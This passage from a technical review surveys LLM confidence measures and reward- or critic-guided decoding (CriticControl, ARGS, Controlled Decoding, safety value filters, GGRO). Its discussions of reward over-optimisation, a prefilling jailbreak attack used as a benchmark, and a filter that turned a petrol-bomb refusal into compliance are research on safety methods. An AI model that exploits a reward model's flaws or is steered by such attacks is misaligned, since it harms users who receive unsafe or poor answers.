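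The evidence is worse for confidence that models state in words. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, had 13 models write two solutions to each problem, choose the better one and state a confidence from 0 to 100. Over 17,420 judgments, average confidence was only half a point higher for right choices than for wrong ones. In 21 of 52 pairs of models and datasets (40%), the model was more confident when it was wrong. If confidence carried no information, this should happen in about half the pairs.

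An average can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the lowest expected calibration error of the six models in one comparison, but it gave 44% of its judgments a confidence of about 98.5%, and 42% of those were wrong. Most of its other judgments had confidence near 50%, which roughly matched their accuracy.

These results do not show that self-evaluation fails in general. Eleven of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest open one had 32 billion. The task was also hard to score, because both solutions could be right or both wrong. Woo and colleagues counted a choice as right if it matched the majority of three language-model judges, who were unanimous in 53% to 75% of cases. When they kept only the unanimous cases, the difference in confidence was still just 0.008. They did not test token probabilities, so their results are weak evidence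 about DeepConf.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found stated confidence more useful. Agents reported their confidence after every action while shopping on a simulated website, doing household tasks in a text simulation or using copies of real websites. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in all three settings, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. Its confidence at the last step still separated successful runs from failed ones well in shopping (AUROC 0.81 to 0.90 across three ways of prompting) and household tasks (0.85 to 0.95), but less well on the copied websites (0.42 to 0.73).

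However, Matsnev ran each task only once per method, so these figures compare runs on different tasks. They suggest that confidence can predict which tasks an agent will fail, but the experiment did not test whether it can pick the best of several actions. Some of the apparent predictive accuracy also came from the length of the runs. Matsnev scored each run by the geometric mean of its step confidences, then repeated the calculation with random numbers in place of the confidences. The random numbers still reached 0.92 to 0.94 on household tasks, because failed runs were longer and the mean tends to fall with every extra step.

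Longer reasoning can improve or worsen calibration, depending on whether it improves the answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of reasoning effort. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut the calibration error by 5.5%. On short factual questions, accuracy hardly rose and the calibration error grew. If a model never learned a fact, more reasoning cannot supply it and can produce more arguments for a wrong guess. On questions the models got wrong at every level, the calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

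Mei and colleagues found that asking a fresh copy of the model to look for flaws in the reasoning made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 better calibrated, but made Claude more overconfident. They measured only calibration, and if extra reasoning inflated every candidate's confidence equally, the ranking would not change. How long a model reasons can even help to separate candidates. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that correct traces soon reached a high, stable confidence, while incorrect ones ran longer and kept fluctuating.

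### Different measures from the same model

A model generates a stated number like any other text, so the number may reflect how people usually talk about confidence. Token probabilities come directly from the computation that produces the text. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answer was always a power of ten. GPT-4o-mini stated ranges that should have contained the truth 90% of the time, but they contained it 63% of the time. Epstein and colleagues also built ranges from the probabilities that the model gave to different powers of ten as the first token of its answer, and these contained the truth 85% of the time. For 99% ranges, the figures were 64% for stated ranges and 90% for ranges from token probabilities. At the 90% level, though, the ranges from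 token probabilities did worse on a score that also penalises width.

Token probabilities can mislead too, especially after a long chain of thought. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) let models reason about multiple-choice questions, added the words "So, the answer is" and read the probability of the chosen option. All seven models were overconfident. For the five reasoning models, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60, so the probability hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The reasoning has usually reached an answer by then, and the probability may mainly reflect that the model is about to repeat it.

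DeepConf instead measures uncertainty about the wording throughout a stretch of reasoning, which can rise even as the probability of the final answer rises. Fu and colleagues associate words such as "wait" and "however" with drops in group confidence, while Ozaki and colleagues found that several phrases containing "wait" were associated with a higher probability for the final answer. A model can spread its probability over many possible next words while it rechecks its work, then put nearly all of it on one option. The phrases may not cause the overconfidence. Telling models to avoid them lowered the calibration error in six of the seven models, but telling models to use them also lowered it in five.

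## CriticControl: a learned critic reweights each next word

A guided decoding method can use a critic to control properties of a model's text token by token, such as whether it is about politics or free of insults. The model's confidence cannot show whether the text has these properties.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, trained a critic for GPT-2 and used it to reweight the model's next-token probabilities. Their method, CriticControl, adapts the actor-critic framework from reinforcement learning, in which a critic's predictions help to train an actor, the network that chooses actions. CriticControl keeps the actor, GPT-2, frozen and uses the critic as GPT-2 generates text. The models are now outdated, but this is still the clearest early example of using an actor-critic value function in decoding.

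### How the critic learns

The frozen model completes a prompt, and a reward model scores the finished text between 0 and 1. The critic learns to predict that score from each prefix of the text. For topic control, the reward model was BART-large-MNLI, a general classifier that estimates how relevant a text is to any named topic. The critic trained on seven topics, including space and politics.

GPT-2 generated the critic's training texts at temperature 2 so that they would vary widely. In the earlier weather example, that temperature would raise the probability of "uncertain" from 9% to 19%. However, the critic then learns the average reward of unusually random completions, which may differ from the average at normal settings.

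FUDGE gave every prefix the label of the finished text. CriticControl instead uses temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next one. The temporal-difference error after t tokens is

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(first t + 1 tokens) − V(first t tokens)

V is the critic's prediction. The reward rₜ is zero until the text ends, when it equals the reward model's score. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count slightly less. Training then minimises

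loss = Σₜ ( δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + … )²

where λ, unrelated to the earlier uses of the letter, controls how much the later errors count. Kim and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 for three successive prefixes, and the finished text scores 0.9. Ignoring the discount, the errors are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. With λ = 1 they add up to 0.5, the difference between the first prediction and the final score. The critic therefore learns from the finished text's score alone, as in FUDGE. With λ = 0 only the 0.2 counts, and the first prediction moves toward the second. With λ = 0.95 the total is 0.47.

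Learning from later predictions reduces noise, because a prediction draws on many texts, while the ending of any one text depends partly on chance. But it also passes mistakes in later predictions back to earlier ones. The topic texts were 80 tokens long, and at these settings an error 80 tokens ahead has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. The critic therefore learns the values of the earliest prefixes almost entirely from its own later predictions.

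### The value-ratio rule

During writing, CriticControl multiplies each candidate token's probability by a ratio of two values:

new P(token) = P(token) × V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

CriticControl makes a token more likely if it raises the expected reward and less likely if it lowers that reward. The critic has to evaluate each token being reweighted, so CriticControl reweights only the ten most likely tokens and leaves the others at their original probabilities.

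Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a prefix with a value of 0.4:

| Token | Probability | Value after token | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.45 |

If each token ended the text, the average reward would rise from 0.40 to 0.575.

This critic is consistent, meaning that its value for the prefix is the average of its values after each possible next word, weighted by the words' original probabilities: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.4. True values also have this property. Dividing by V(prefix) therefore makes the new probabilities add up to one.

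If the rule covers the whole vocabulary, consistency also determines the probabilities of complete texts. Multiplying the ratios for a text cancels each numerator except the last with the next denominator, so the text's original probability is multiplied by R(text) / V(prompt). This factor is nine times as large for a text with reward 0.9 as for one with reward 0.1. The result is the reward-tilted target from the first section, with log R as the reward and a weight of 1 on the penalty for drifting. The rule has no setting for stronger or weaker control.

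A trained critic is never perfectly consistent. If it valued the prefix at 0.5 instead of 0.4, the new probabilities would be 0.20, 0.24 and 0.36, which add up to only 0.80. Rescaling would fix this, because an error in V(prefix) changes all three probabilities by the same factor. Rescaling would not fix an error in the value after a single token. If the critic valued A at 0.3 instead of 0.2, A would end up with 33% after rescaling instead of 25%.

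Rescaling also doesn't remove an error in V(prefix) when the rule covers only ten tokens. If those ten should keep 90% of the total probability but the critic overrates the prefix by a quarter, their share falls to 88%, and the tokens the critic never evaluated gain the difference.

#### Small errors in long texts

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) showed that such errors can compound. In its example, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the goal is text without *c*. A perfect critic would leave *a* and *b* equally likely. If the critic instead overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, the model writes the letter *a* 52.4% of the time. This is hardly noticeable in 100 letters, but in 10,000 letters the model writes about 5,240 *a*'s instead of 5,000, almost five standard deviations too many. No text contains a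 *c*, so the reward is still perfect, but the texts are no longer typical of the target distribution.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that errors do not build up in this way if the critic is consistent, even if it is the exact critic for a slightly different reward. For inconsistent critics, they propose backtracking, which sometimes erases tokens already accepted. This helps because a bad token may lower the critic's score only after the next token is added. Their algorithm adds or erases tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the model and the critic. If it runs long enough and the scores for finished texts are right, it samples from the correct target distribution despite errors in the values of prefixes. It produced more accurate distributions than simpler sampling methods when generating nested brackets and test cases for Python programs.

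### Topic, sentiment and toxicity

In the topic control test, GPT-2 medium continued 20 neutral prompts on each of the seven training topics, and human raters judged whether the text was on topic. Perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL measured fluency, with lower values being better.

| Method | On topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 medium | 0.16 | 14.1 |
| PPLM | 0.45 | 62.7 |
| FUDGE | 0.78 | 69.1 |
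| CriticControl | 0.89 | 17.2 |
| CriticControl, unseen topics | 0.73 | 17.6 |

The last row covers topics the critic was not trained on, such as food, cars and music. FUDGE and PPLM needed a list of words for each topic, while this critic needed only the topic's name. The result suggests that the critic learned something general about relevance, though there is no figure for plain GPT-2 on the new topics to compare it with.

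The gap between CriticControl and FUDGE is less certain than it looks because Kim and colleagues took the baseline success rates from the FUDGE paper. The 0.78 comes from raters Yang and Klein hired to compare FUDGE with plain GPT-2, and those raters never saw CriticControl's texts.

The perplexities are even harder to compare. Yang and Klein sampled FUDGE's tokens from the ten most likely, while CriticControl used greedy decoding, always taking the top token after reweighting, with a penalty for repetition. Greedy decoding by itself tends to lower perplexity. In Yang and Klein's measurements, which used a different model to compute perplexity, FUDGE's was only 10% above plain GPT-2's (40.7 against 37.1), but in the table above it is almost five times GPT-2's. The grammar score for plain GPT-2 also differs between the two papers, while FUDGE's is the same. Kim and colleagues probably generated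 new GPT-2 texts under different settings and kept the old success rate.

In the sentiment test, models had to continue film reviews positively. A classifier labelled 90% of CriticControl's texts positive, compared with 57% for plain GPT-2 and 84% for GeDi. Retraining GPT-2 with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, raised its score to 94%, and adding CriticControl to the retrained model raised it to 99%. However, the same classifier had provided the reward for training the critic, so any text that exploited the classifier's flaws would also have been counted as positive.

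For detoxification, CriticControl cut GPT-2 large's toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.081. The best baseline, DExperts, reached 0.128. It combines the model's logits with those of two other models, one trained on harmless text and one on toxic text. The baseline figures again came from an earlier paper.

Kim and colleagues also asked raters to compare pairs of texts, which avoids relying on borrowed figures. Each cell below gives the share of pairs in which raters preferred CriticControl, then the share in which they preferred the alternative. Raters judged the remaining pairs equal.

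| Task and alternative | Better controlled | More fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, FUDGE | 53% to 32% | 46% to 34% |
| Topic, plain GPT-2 | 59% to 18% | 36% to 29% |
| Sentiment, GeDi | 35% to 35% | 42% to 32% |
| Sentiment, plain GPT-2 | 41% to 36% | 38% to 44% |
| Toxicity, DExperts | 50% to 35% | 48% to 30% |
| Toxicity, plain GPT-2 | 45% to 37% | 39% to 37% |

These results support the claim about topic control, but the other gains are much smaller than in the automatic scores. The sentiment and toxicity comparisons used 200 pairs each, so CriticControl's leads over plain GPT-2 in control (41% to 36% for sentiment, 45% to 37% for toxicity) could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to say which of two positive texts is more positive. This could explain the tie with GeDi, but it is a less convincing explanation for the small sentiment lead over plain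 GPT-2, since the classifier labelled 43% of GPT-2's texts negative.

Kim and colleagues also examined which words the critic promoted. For politics, it multiplied the probability of "terrorism" by about 1.5, and for science it suppressed "felt" and "depressed". The detoxification critic suppressed insults, but it also promoted words such as "application" and the fragment "sci". They attribute this to factual subjects giving the model less opportunity to be abusive. If so, the critic's weights reflected how a word affects later text, but they also changed the subject, which a toxicity score doesn't penalise.

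### Word-level critics after GPT-2

Instruction-tuned models soon made topic and tone easier to control, since users could request them in the prompt. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) retested 12 systems, not including CriticControl, with the same prompts and several classifiers. Most did worse than their original papers had reported. GeDi produced the requested sentiment 91% of the time, as did Llama-2 70B when prompted with a plain instruction. DExperts did so 50% of the time, which is what a system that ignored the request would score. Specialised control still had an advantage on topic, where GeDi scored 84% and Llama-2 70B scored 56%.

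Critics could still improve models already trained with reinforcement learning. PPO trains a critic alongside the model, but developers usually discard the critic afterwards. Liu and colleagues kept it and used it in a tree search that looks several tokens ahead. The share of texts with the requested positive sentiment rose from 52% to 87%, while choosing the best of 50 complete samples brought no gain. They roughly estimate that a search with 50 simulations per token makes generating text 100 times slower.

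They also tried the critic without the search, and a chatbot's average reward fell from 1.72 to 0.89, whereas with the search it rose to 1.75. The drop shows that one-step guidance can lower reward, but it doesn't directly test CriticControl's rule. The one-step version chose among the model's most likely tokens by value alone, whereas CriticControl multiplies the value by the model's probability.

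*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returned to word-level critics, using them to guide newer models, Qwen3 and Llama-3, with up to 14 billion parameters. Its rule multiplies a token's probability by exp(V), which also works for negative rewards. The rule only approximates the reward-tilted target, which requires the average of exp(R). If a token leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, V is 1 and the rule gives a factor of e¹ ≈ 2.7, but the correct factor is (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.2.

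Hu and colleagues found that critics trained to predict the same final reward from every prefix tended to give nearly uniform values. Such critics don't help choose between tokens, because equal factors cancel in the rescaling. Their alternative requires only that the critic's average prediction over a text match the text's reward. On requests for harmful content, Qwen3-1.7B's average reward was −6.5 without guidance, 13.0 with a critic trained the usual way and 16.3 with the alternative. But matching the average does not ensure that each prediction is the true value of its prefix, so the new critic is not guaranteed to be consistent.

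They also guided only the tokens where the model was uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution. The best results usually came from guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens, and guiding more sometimes made the text worse. Guiding about 20% roughly matched best-of-8 with a quarter of the compute. The main judge was a reward model from the same series as the one used in training, so the two may share flaws. However, GPT-4o ranked the methods similarly in a smaller check.

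Other recent critics predict something more specific than human approval. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a critic to predict how much text remains. Every token carries the same small penalty, so each finished text provides an exact training target at every position, without a reward model. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) uses a critic to score candidate reasoning tokens in models that turn images and instructions into actions. The method stores the computation for the existing prefix, so scoring a candidate takes only one more pass through the critic.

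*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) used a critic to guide long mathematical reasoning. It trained the critic on 2.5 million reasoning traces, labelling every token with the final outcome, but used it to choose between whole blocks of text rather than individual tokens.

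## ARGS: a reward model guides decoding, and what happens when it is pushed too hard

CriticControl needs a new critic for each goal. ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), uses a reward model directly in place of a critic, and developers can often download a ready-made one for helpful and harmless answers. The paper proposes ARGS as an alternative to retraining with PPO, which developers must repeat whenever the reward model changes.

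### The scoring rule

At each step, ARGS takes the k most likely next tokens, appends each one to the prefix and has the reward model score the result. Each token's total score is

score(token) = LM(token) + w · r(prefix + token)

LM is the language model's own score for the token, r is the reward and w is the reward weight. The greedy version of ARGS picks the highest-scoring token, and another version samples from a softmax over the k scores.

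The three weather words have logits of 2, 1 and 0. If the reward is 1.5 after "uncertain" and 0 after the other two, "sunny" still has the highest score when w = 1, with 2 against 1.5 for "uncertain". When w = 1.5, "uncertain" has the highest score, with 2.25 against 2 for "sunny".

The main test used HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on the preferred replies and trained a reward model whose scores matched the workers' choices on 74.6% of held-out pairs. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer at least as good as the greedy one on 64.3% of 300 prompts.

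The 19.6% reward figure is weak evidence because the same reward model guided the text and graded it. The percentage also means little because reward models learn only from differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the model's preferences unchanged but shrink the percentage. The GPT-4 comparison is more independent, but its win-or-tie rate counts every tie as a success, so a system would score above 50% against an equally good one.

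ARGS needs k reward evaluations for every token it writes. Khanov and colleagues found little difference in quality between k = 10 and k = 40. In a later test in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), going from 10 to 20 candidates raised the time per answer from 30 to 55 seconds without raising the reward.

### Finished answers and fragments

The reward model is trained to compare complete answers, and that training doesn't determine what score a fragment should get. The version of ARGS that Wang and colleagues use appends an end-of-text marker to every candidate before scoring it, so the reward model scores each fragment as if the answer ended there. As a result, a fragment that would pass as a short answer can outscore the opening of a better, longer one.

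Hu and colleagues compared the word-level critics from the previous section with ARGS on 100 prompts per test. On harmful requests, their best critic raised Qwen3-1.7B's average reward by more than 20 points, while ARGS raised it by only 3. On ordinary instructions, the critic raised the average from 1.8 to 5.5, while ARGS lowered it to −9.6. But the reward model used for ARGS in these tests had only 1.7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter models as both the language model and the reward model, and found that ARGS raised the average reward in all four of their settings.

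### Controlled Decoding

The Controlled Decoding method of Mudgal and colleagues trains a scorer specifically for prefixes. As in CriticControl, the scorer learns from the base model's own texts and the rewards they receive. At each position before the end, its target is the average of its own predictions over the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CriticControl used only the next token that appeared in the text, which makes its targets noisier.

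The trained scorer can guide the model token by token or in blocks. The token-level method multiplies each candidate token's probability by the exponential of its weighted value. The block method samples several continuations of a fixed length from the model, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats from there. If a block is as long as the whole answer, this is best-of-N. Shorter blocks let the method drop a bad opening early. The block method also needs only one score per block, instead of one for every candidate token.

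Training on prefixes does not guarantee good guidance. Wang and colleagues tested the token-level version of Controlled Decoding on HH-RLHF. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the average reward from 2.76 to 3.09, while ARGS raised it to 3.23. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, ARGS raised the reward from −0.24 to 1.87, but Controlled Decoding barely helped. With one reward model, the reward from Controlled Decoding fell as the weight rose, and with another it improved by at most 0.06. Doubling the training data did not help. They suspect that the scorer failed to generalise to new prompts. ARGS avoids this risk by using the reward model itself.

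### Raising the reward weight

Setting the weight w too high can cause two kinds of failure. Khanov and colleagues saw the milder one, in which average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, while the answers became less relevant to their prompts. A developer who tracks the reward would notice this failure but would miss the other, over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated over-optimisation in ARGS in February 2026. They ran it on Qwen3-8B with reward weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, generated answers to 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts, and had GPT-4 compare 300 of them with the unguided model's answers. They found no sign of over-optimisation at 0.5. At higher weights the average reward kept rising, but the guided answers won or tied in fewer than 40% of comparisons.

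Best-of-N has the same weakness. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, where accuracy can be measured without relying on a judge's taste. As N grew from 2 to 48, the reward of the chosen answers kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then declined. Some answers with coherent but faulty reasoning get very high rewards, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

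Reward models also rank answers differently, so they cannot all be accurate. Wang and colleagues had two reward models rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The models ordered 40% of answer pairs differently and ranked the same answer first for only 20% of prompts, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

### What a bound on the reward buys and costs

Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with the reward for each token capped at either 5 or 2. Both caps lowered the measured reward but gave better win-or-tie rates than uncapped ARGS at the higher weights. With the cap of 2, over-optimisation did not appear even at the highest weight.

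Bounding the reward should help because it limits how improbable a token greedy ARGS can choose. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, and LM is the log-probability of a token, the reward can raise one token's score relative to another's by at most wB. Greedy ARGS can therefore choose a token only if its probability is at least exp(−wB) times that of the most likely token. For B = 2, this minimum is 14% when w = 1 and 1.8% when w = 2. For B = 5 and w = 2, it is about 0.005%, which excludes almost nothing.

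Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for complete answers, showing that the KL divergence from the original model is at most on the order of wB. This result does not strictly cover their experiment, because the caps limited only high rewards and a very low reward could still rule out the model's preferred token. ARGS also applies the reward at every token, so small departures can add up over a long answer.

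A cap erases differences between good answers. If B is 2, answers with rewards of 2.5 and 6 both count as 2, so the method cannot use the reward to choose between them. Wang and colleagues measured this drawback on SHP, a set of questions from Reddit, using weights low enough to avoid over-optimisation. Capping hardly changed the reward of ARGS (3.26 to 3.29), but reduced that of Controlled Decoding from 3.10 to 2.96, about the same as with no guidance.

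A tight bound on rewards also preserves the original model's biases. In an example from the same paper, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2. Using those values as rewards with w = 1 raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 would raise it to 69%. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, the share could not exceed 23%.

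Wang and colleagues prove that the best way to use a bounded reward range is to give answers above a certain threshold the full reward B and the rest 0. The threshold differs for each prompt and equals the average value to the user of the answers that the guided model then gives. In practice they replace the sharp step with a smooth S-shaped curve. On SHP this raised the reward to 3.40 for ARGS and 3.37 for Controlled Decoding. Across all their settings, GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as those of the unmodified methods in 59% to 75% of comparisons. The curve still flattens differences among answers far above the threshold, so it shifts the first drawback of capping to those answers but doesn't remove it.

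### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

A bound limits how far guidance can move each token. Sparse junction steering, the method by which Hu and colleagues guide only the uncertain tokens, instead leaves most tokens alone. Before each token, it computes the entropy:

H = − Σ P(token) log P(token)

If the entropy H exceeds a threshold, the critic reweights the ten most likely tokens. Otherwise the model generates the next token without the critic. The original weather probabilities (67%, 24% and 9%) have an entropy of 0.83, while three equal probabilities would have an entropy of 1.10. The best threshold was about 1.0 across models and tasks, so the critic would intervene only if the probabilities were equal.

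Hu and colleagues first compared entropy with three other ways to choose the tokens: picking them at random, guiding only the start of the answer, and using a measure of how far back the model's attention reached. Random choice did poorly, so the benefit does not come merely from intervening less. Guiding the start worked fairly well on harmful requests, where the uncertain tokens tend to come early, but did worse on ordinary instructions. Entropy was the most reliable across both kinds of request.

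The full tests used 330 harmful requests, 805 ordinary instructions and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o rated 100 answers from each of the first two sets on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Model and test | No guidance | Every token | Uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
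| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Qwen3-4B's results on instructions look like a mild case of over-optimisation. Guiding every token raised its average reward from 2.4 to 9.7, but GPT-4o's rating did not change. Guiding only the uncertain tokens raised the reward to 11.1 and the rating to 7.69. Most of the other differences between the last two columns are small enough to be chance, so the main advantage of guiding only uncertain tokens in those cases is that it takes less computation.

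With ten candidates and a critic as large as the model, guiding every token takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary generation. Guiding a fifth of the tokens takes about twice as much. Hu and colleagues also combined the method with best-of-N. The combination needed fewer samples than best-of-N alone to reach the same quality, and it ran 5.5 to 18.9 times faster. Memory use roughly doubled because the critic has to be loaded too.

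Entropy is only a rough guide to which tokens matter. A model can assign high probability to a harmful word, and the method would then leave it in place.

### Filtering tokens by a safety value

The model's uncertainty about how to continue doesn't measure the risk that its answer will be unsafe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that intervenes only when a token would make an unsafe ending too likely. It uses a value V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues as usual. The filter removes every token that would take V below a threshold c, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens without changing their ratios. ARGS and Controlled Decoding instead favour the higher-valued of two safe tokens.

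In practice, the model draws one token and the filter checks it. If the token fails, the model draws up to 39 more and the filter accepts the first that passes. If none passes, the filter takes the token with the highest value.

Einbinder and colleagues also bound how often the filter disturbs answers that would have been safe anyway. If a prompt gets a safe answer with probability p, the share of safe answers whose value ever drops below c is at most

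(c / (1 − c)) · ((1 − p) / p)

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, this is 4.8%. The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, which start at 1 to 9 and would have to grow 21-fold to reach 7 to 3. Among answers that end safely, the expected next value of these odds equals their current value, as with a gambler's stake in a fair game. Such a stake grows 21-fold with a probability of at most 1/21.

This bound requires the true values, but a trained estimator only approximates them. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set c by experiment. They generate answers to held-out prompts, keep the safe ones and find the threshold that would disturb at most a chosen share α of them. For new prompts of the same kind, the share of safe answers disturbed then stays within α on average, however poor the estimator is. A poor estimator forces a lower threshold, which catches fewer unsafe answers.

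The estimator is a small network that reads the model's hidden states without changing them. It was trained on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled answers each, and Llama-3.1-8B labelled the answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows results on HH-RLHF, where 84% of the unguided answers were harmless.

| Limit α | Answers unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 69 |
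| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 62 |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57 |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 45 |

The strictest limit brought no measurable gain in safety. Reaching 93.5% safety required letting the filter disturb up to 45% of the safe answers, so the guarantee is strong only at settings where the filter does little. Some of the lost helpfulness is intended, because the judge model scored refusals to help with crimes as unhelpful. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, had also labelled the training answers, so the safety figures may reflect its mistakes. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of its safety labels by hand and agreed with 91% of them.

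The filter kept answers much closer to the original model's than ARGS and Controlled Decoding did with the same value estimator. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was similar or better on two datasets and no better on a third. This comparison used a version of ARGS that adds the value to a token's probability, not its log-probability, so the results do not apply directly to the version Wang and colleagues tested.

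The filter can also make a safe answer worse. When asked about making petrol bombs, the unguided model declined and suggested learning about their history instead. The filter rejected one word of that refusal, and the replacement led into a description of how the weapon is made. With exact values, filtering can only raise the probability of a safe answer, but a particular answer can still become less safe.

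### Tokens the model would not propose

All these methods choose among the model's own proposals. Lin and Zhang object that search alone cannot recover good answers if they are rare among those proposals. The objection applies most directly to best-of-N. A token-level method can reach very improbable text by making many small choices. For example, if it picks ten tokens in a row that each have a probability of 5%, it produces a passage the model would write about once in 10 trillion attempts. But each token must still be among the model's top candidates.

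Their alternative, gradient-guided reward optimisation (GGRO), uses the reward model to choose some tokens instead. When the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold, GGRO computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens of the draft. This gradient roughly estimates how much placing each vocabulary token at that position would change the reward. GGRO inserts the token with the highest estimate, and the language model continues from it until the next uncertain position. GGRO repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

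Lin and Zhang tested GGRO on harmful requests with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of a compliant answer and the model has to continue it. The model then rarely proposes a refusal. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on two Llama models, and the larger model's accuracy and running time on MMLU-Pro.

| Method | Attacks, 8B model | Attacks, 3B model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes per 100 questions |
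|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0% | 67.8% | 44.1% | not reported |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 64.8% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 65.9% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 59.4% | 54.0% | 367 |

In an ablation that isolates the effect of the gradient, the model proposed all the segments itself and the rest of the method stayed the same. The attack success rate on the larger model rose from 26% to 38%, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell only from 54.0% to 52.9%. The source of the segments therefore mattered a lot under attack but little for ordinary questions, where the model already proposes good answers fairly often.

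GGRO was slower, however, on the short answers of HH-RLHF, where it took 252 minutes per 100 prompts, compared with 212 for ARGS and 201 for best-of-64. It also refused 3.6% of harmless requests, while best-of-64 refused 0.4% and the unguided model 6.0%.

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro kept rising as Lin and Zhang increased the number of attempts per segment from one to eight, even though following the gradient could lead to over-optimisation by favouring text that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. They attribute the continued rise to the small number of candidates, which makes extreme rewards less likely. When they sampled the inserted tokens at random from the gradient's suggestions instead of taking the best one, the text often became incoherent.

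GGRO is still partly limited by the original model. An inserted token can turn a harmful answer toward a refusal that the model can already generate, but the model still has to generate the rest.

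## Learned critics for partial solutions to mathematics problems

A program can check the final answer to most mathematics problems, so a critic for mathematics can learn from whether solutions turn out right. Xie and colleagues had the model grade its own steps. Most later work on mathematics uses a separate network, called a process reward model or step critic. It reads a problem and a partial solution and estimates the probability that the latest step is right. If rₜ is its estimate for step t, and the label cₜ is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, training minimises

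loss = −(1/T) Σₜ [ cₜ log rₜ + (1 − cₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ]

over the T steps of each solution. The score of a whole prefix is often its lowest step score, since one wrong step can spoil a solution.

### Where the step labels come from

Labelling steps by hand is expensive. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset, people labelled 800,000 steps in about 75,000 solutions. Math-Shepherd's labels, about 4 million in total, come instead from rollouts, in which a language model completes the solution several times from each step. The label depends on how often the model reaches the right answer. Some researchers skip the rollouts and ask a language model to judge each step.

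Rollouts measure a step's correctness only indirectly, because a strong model may recover from a faulty step and a weak one may fail after a sound step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes much of the noise in the labels to this dependence on the model that completes the solution. Human labels cost more, but they do not make the critic depend on one model, as *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out.

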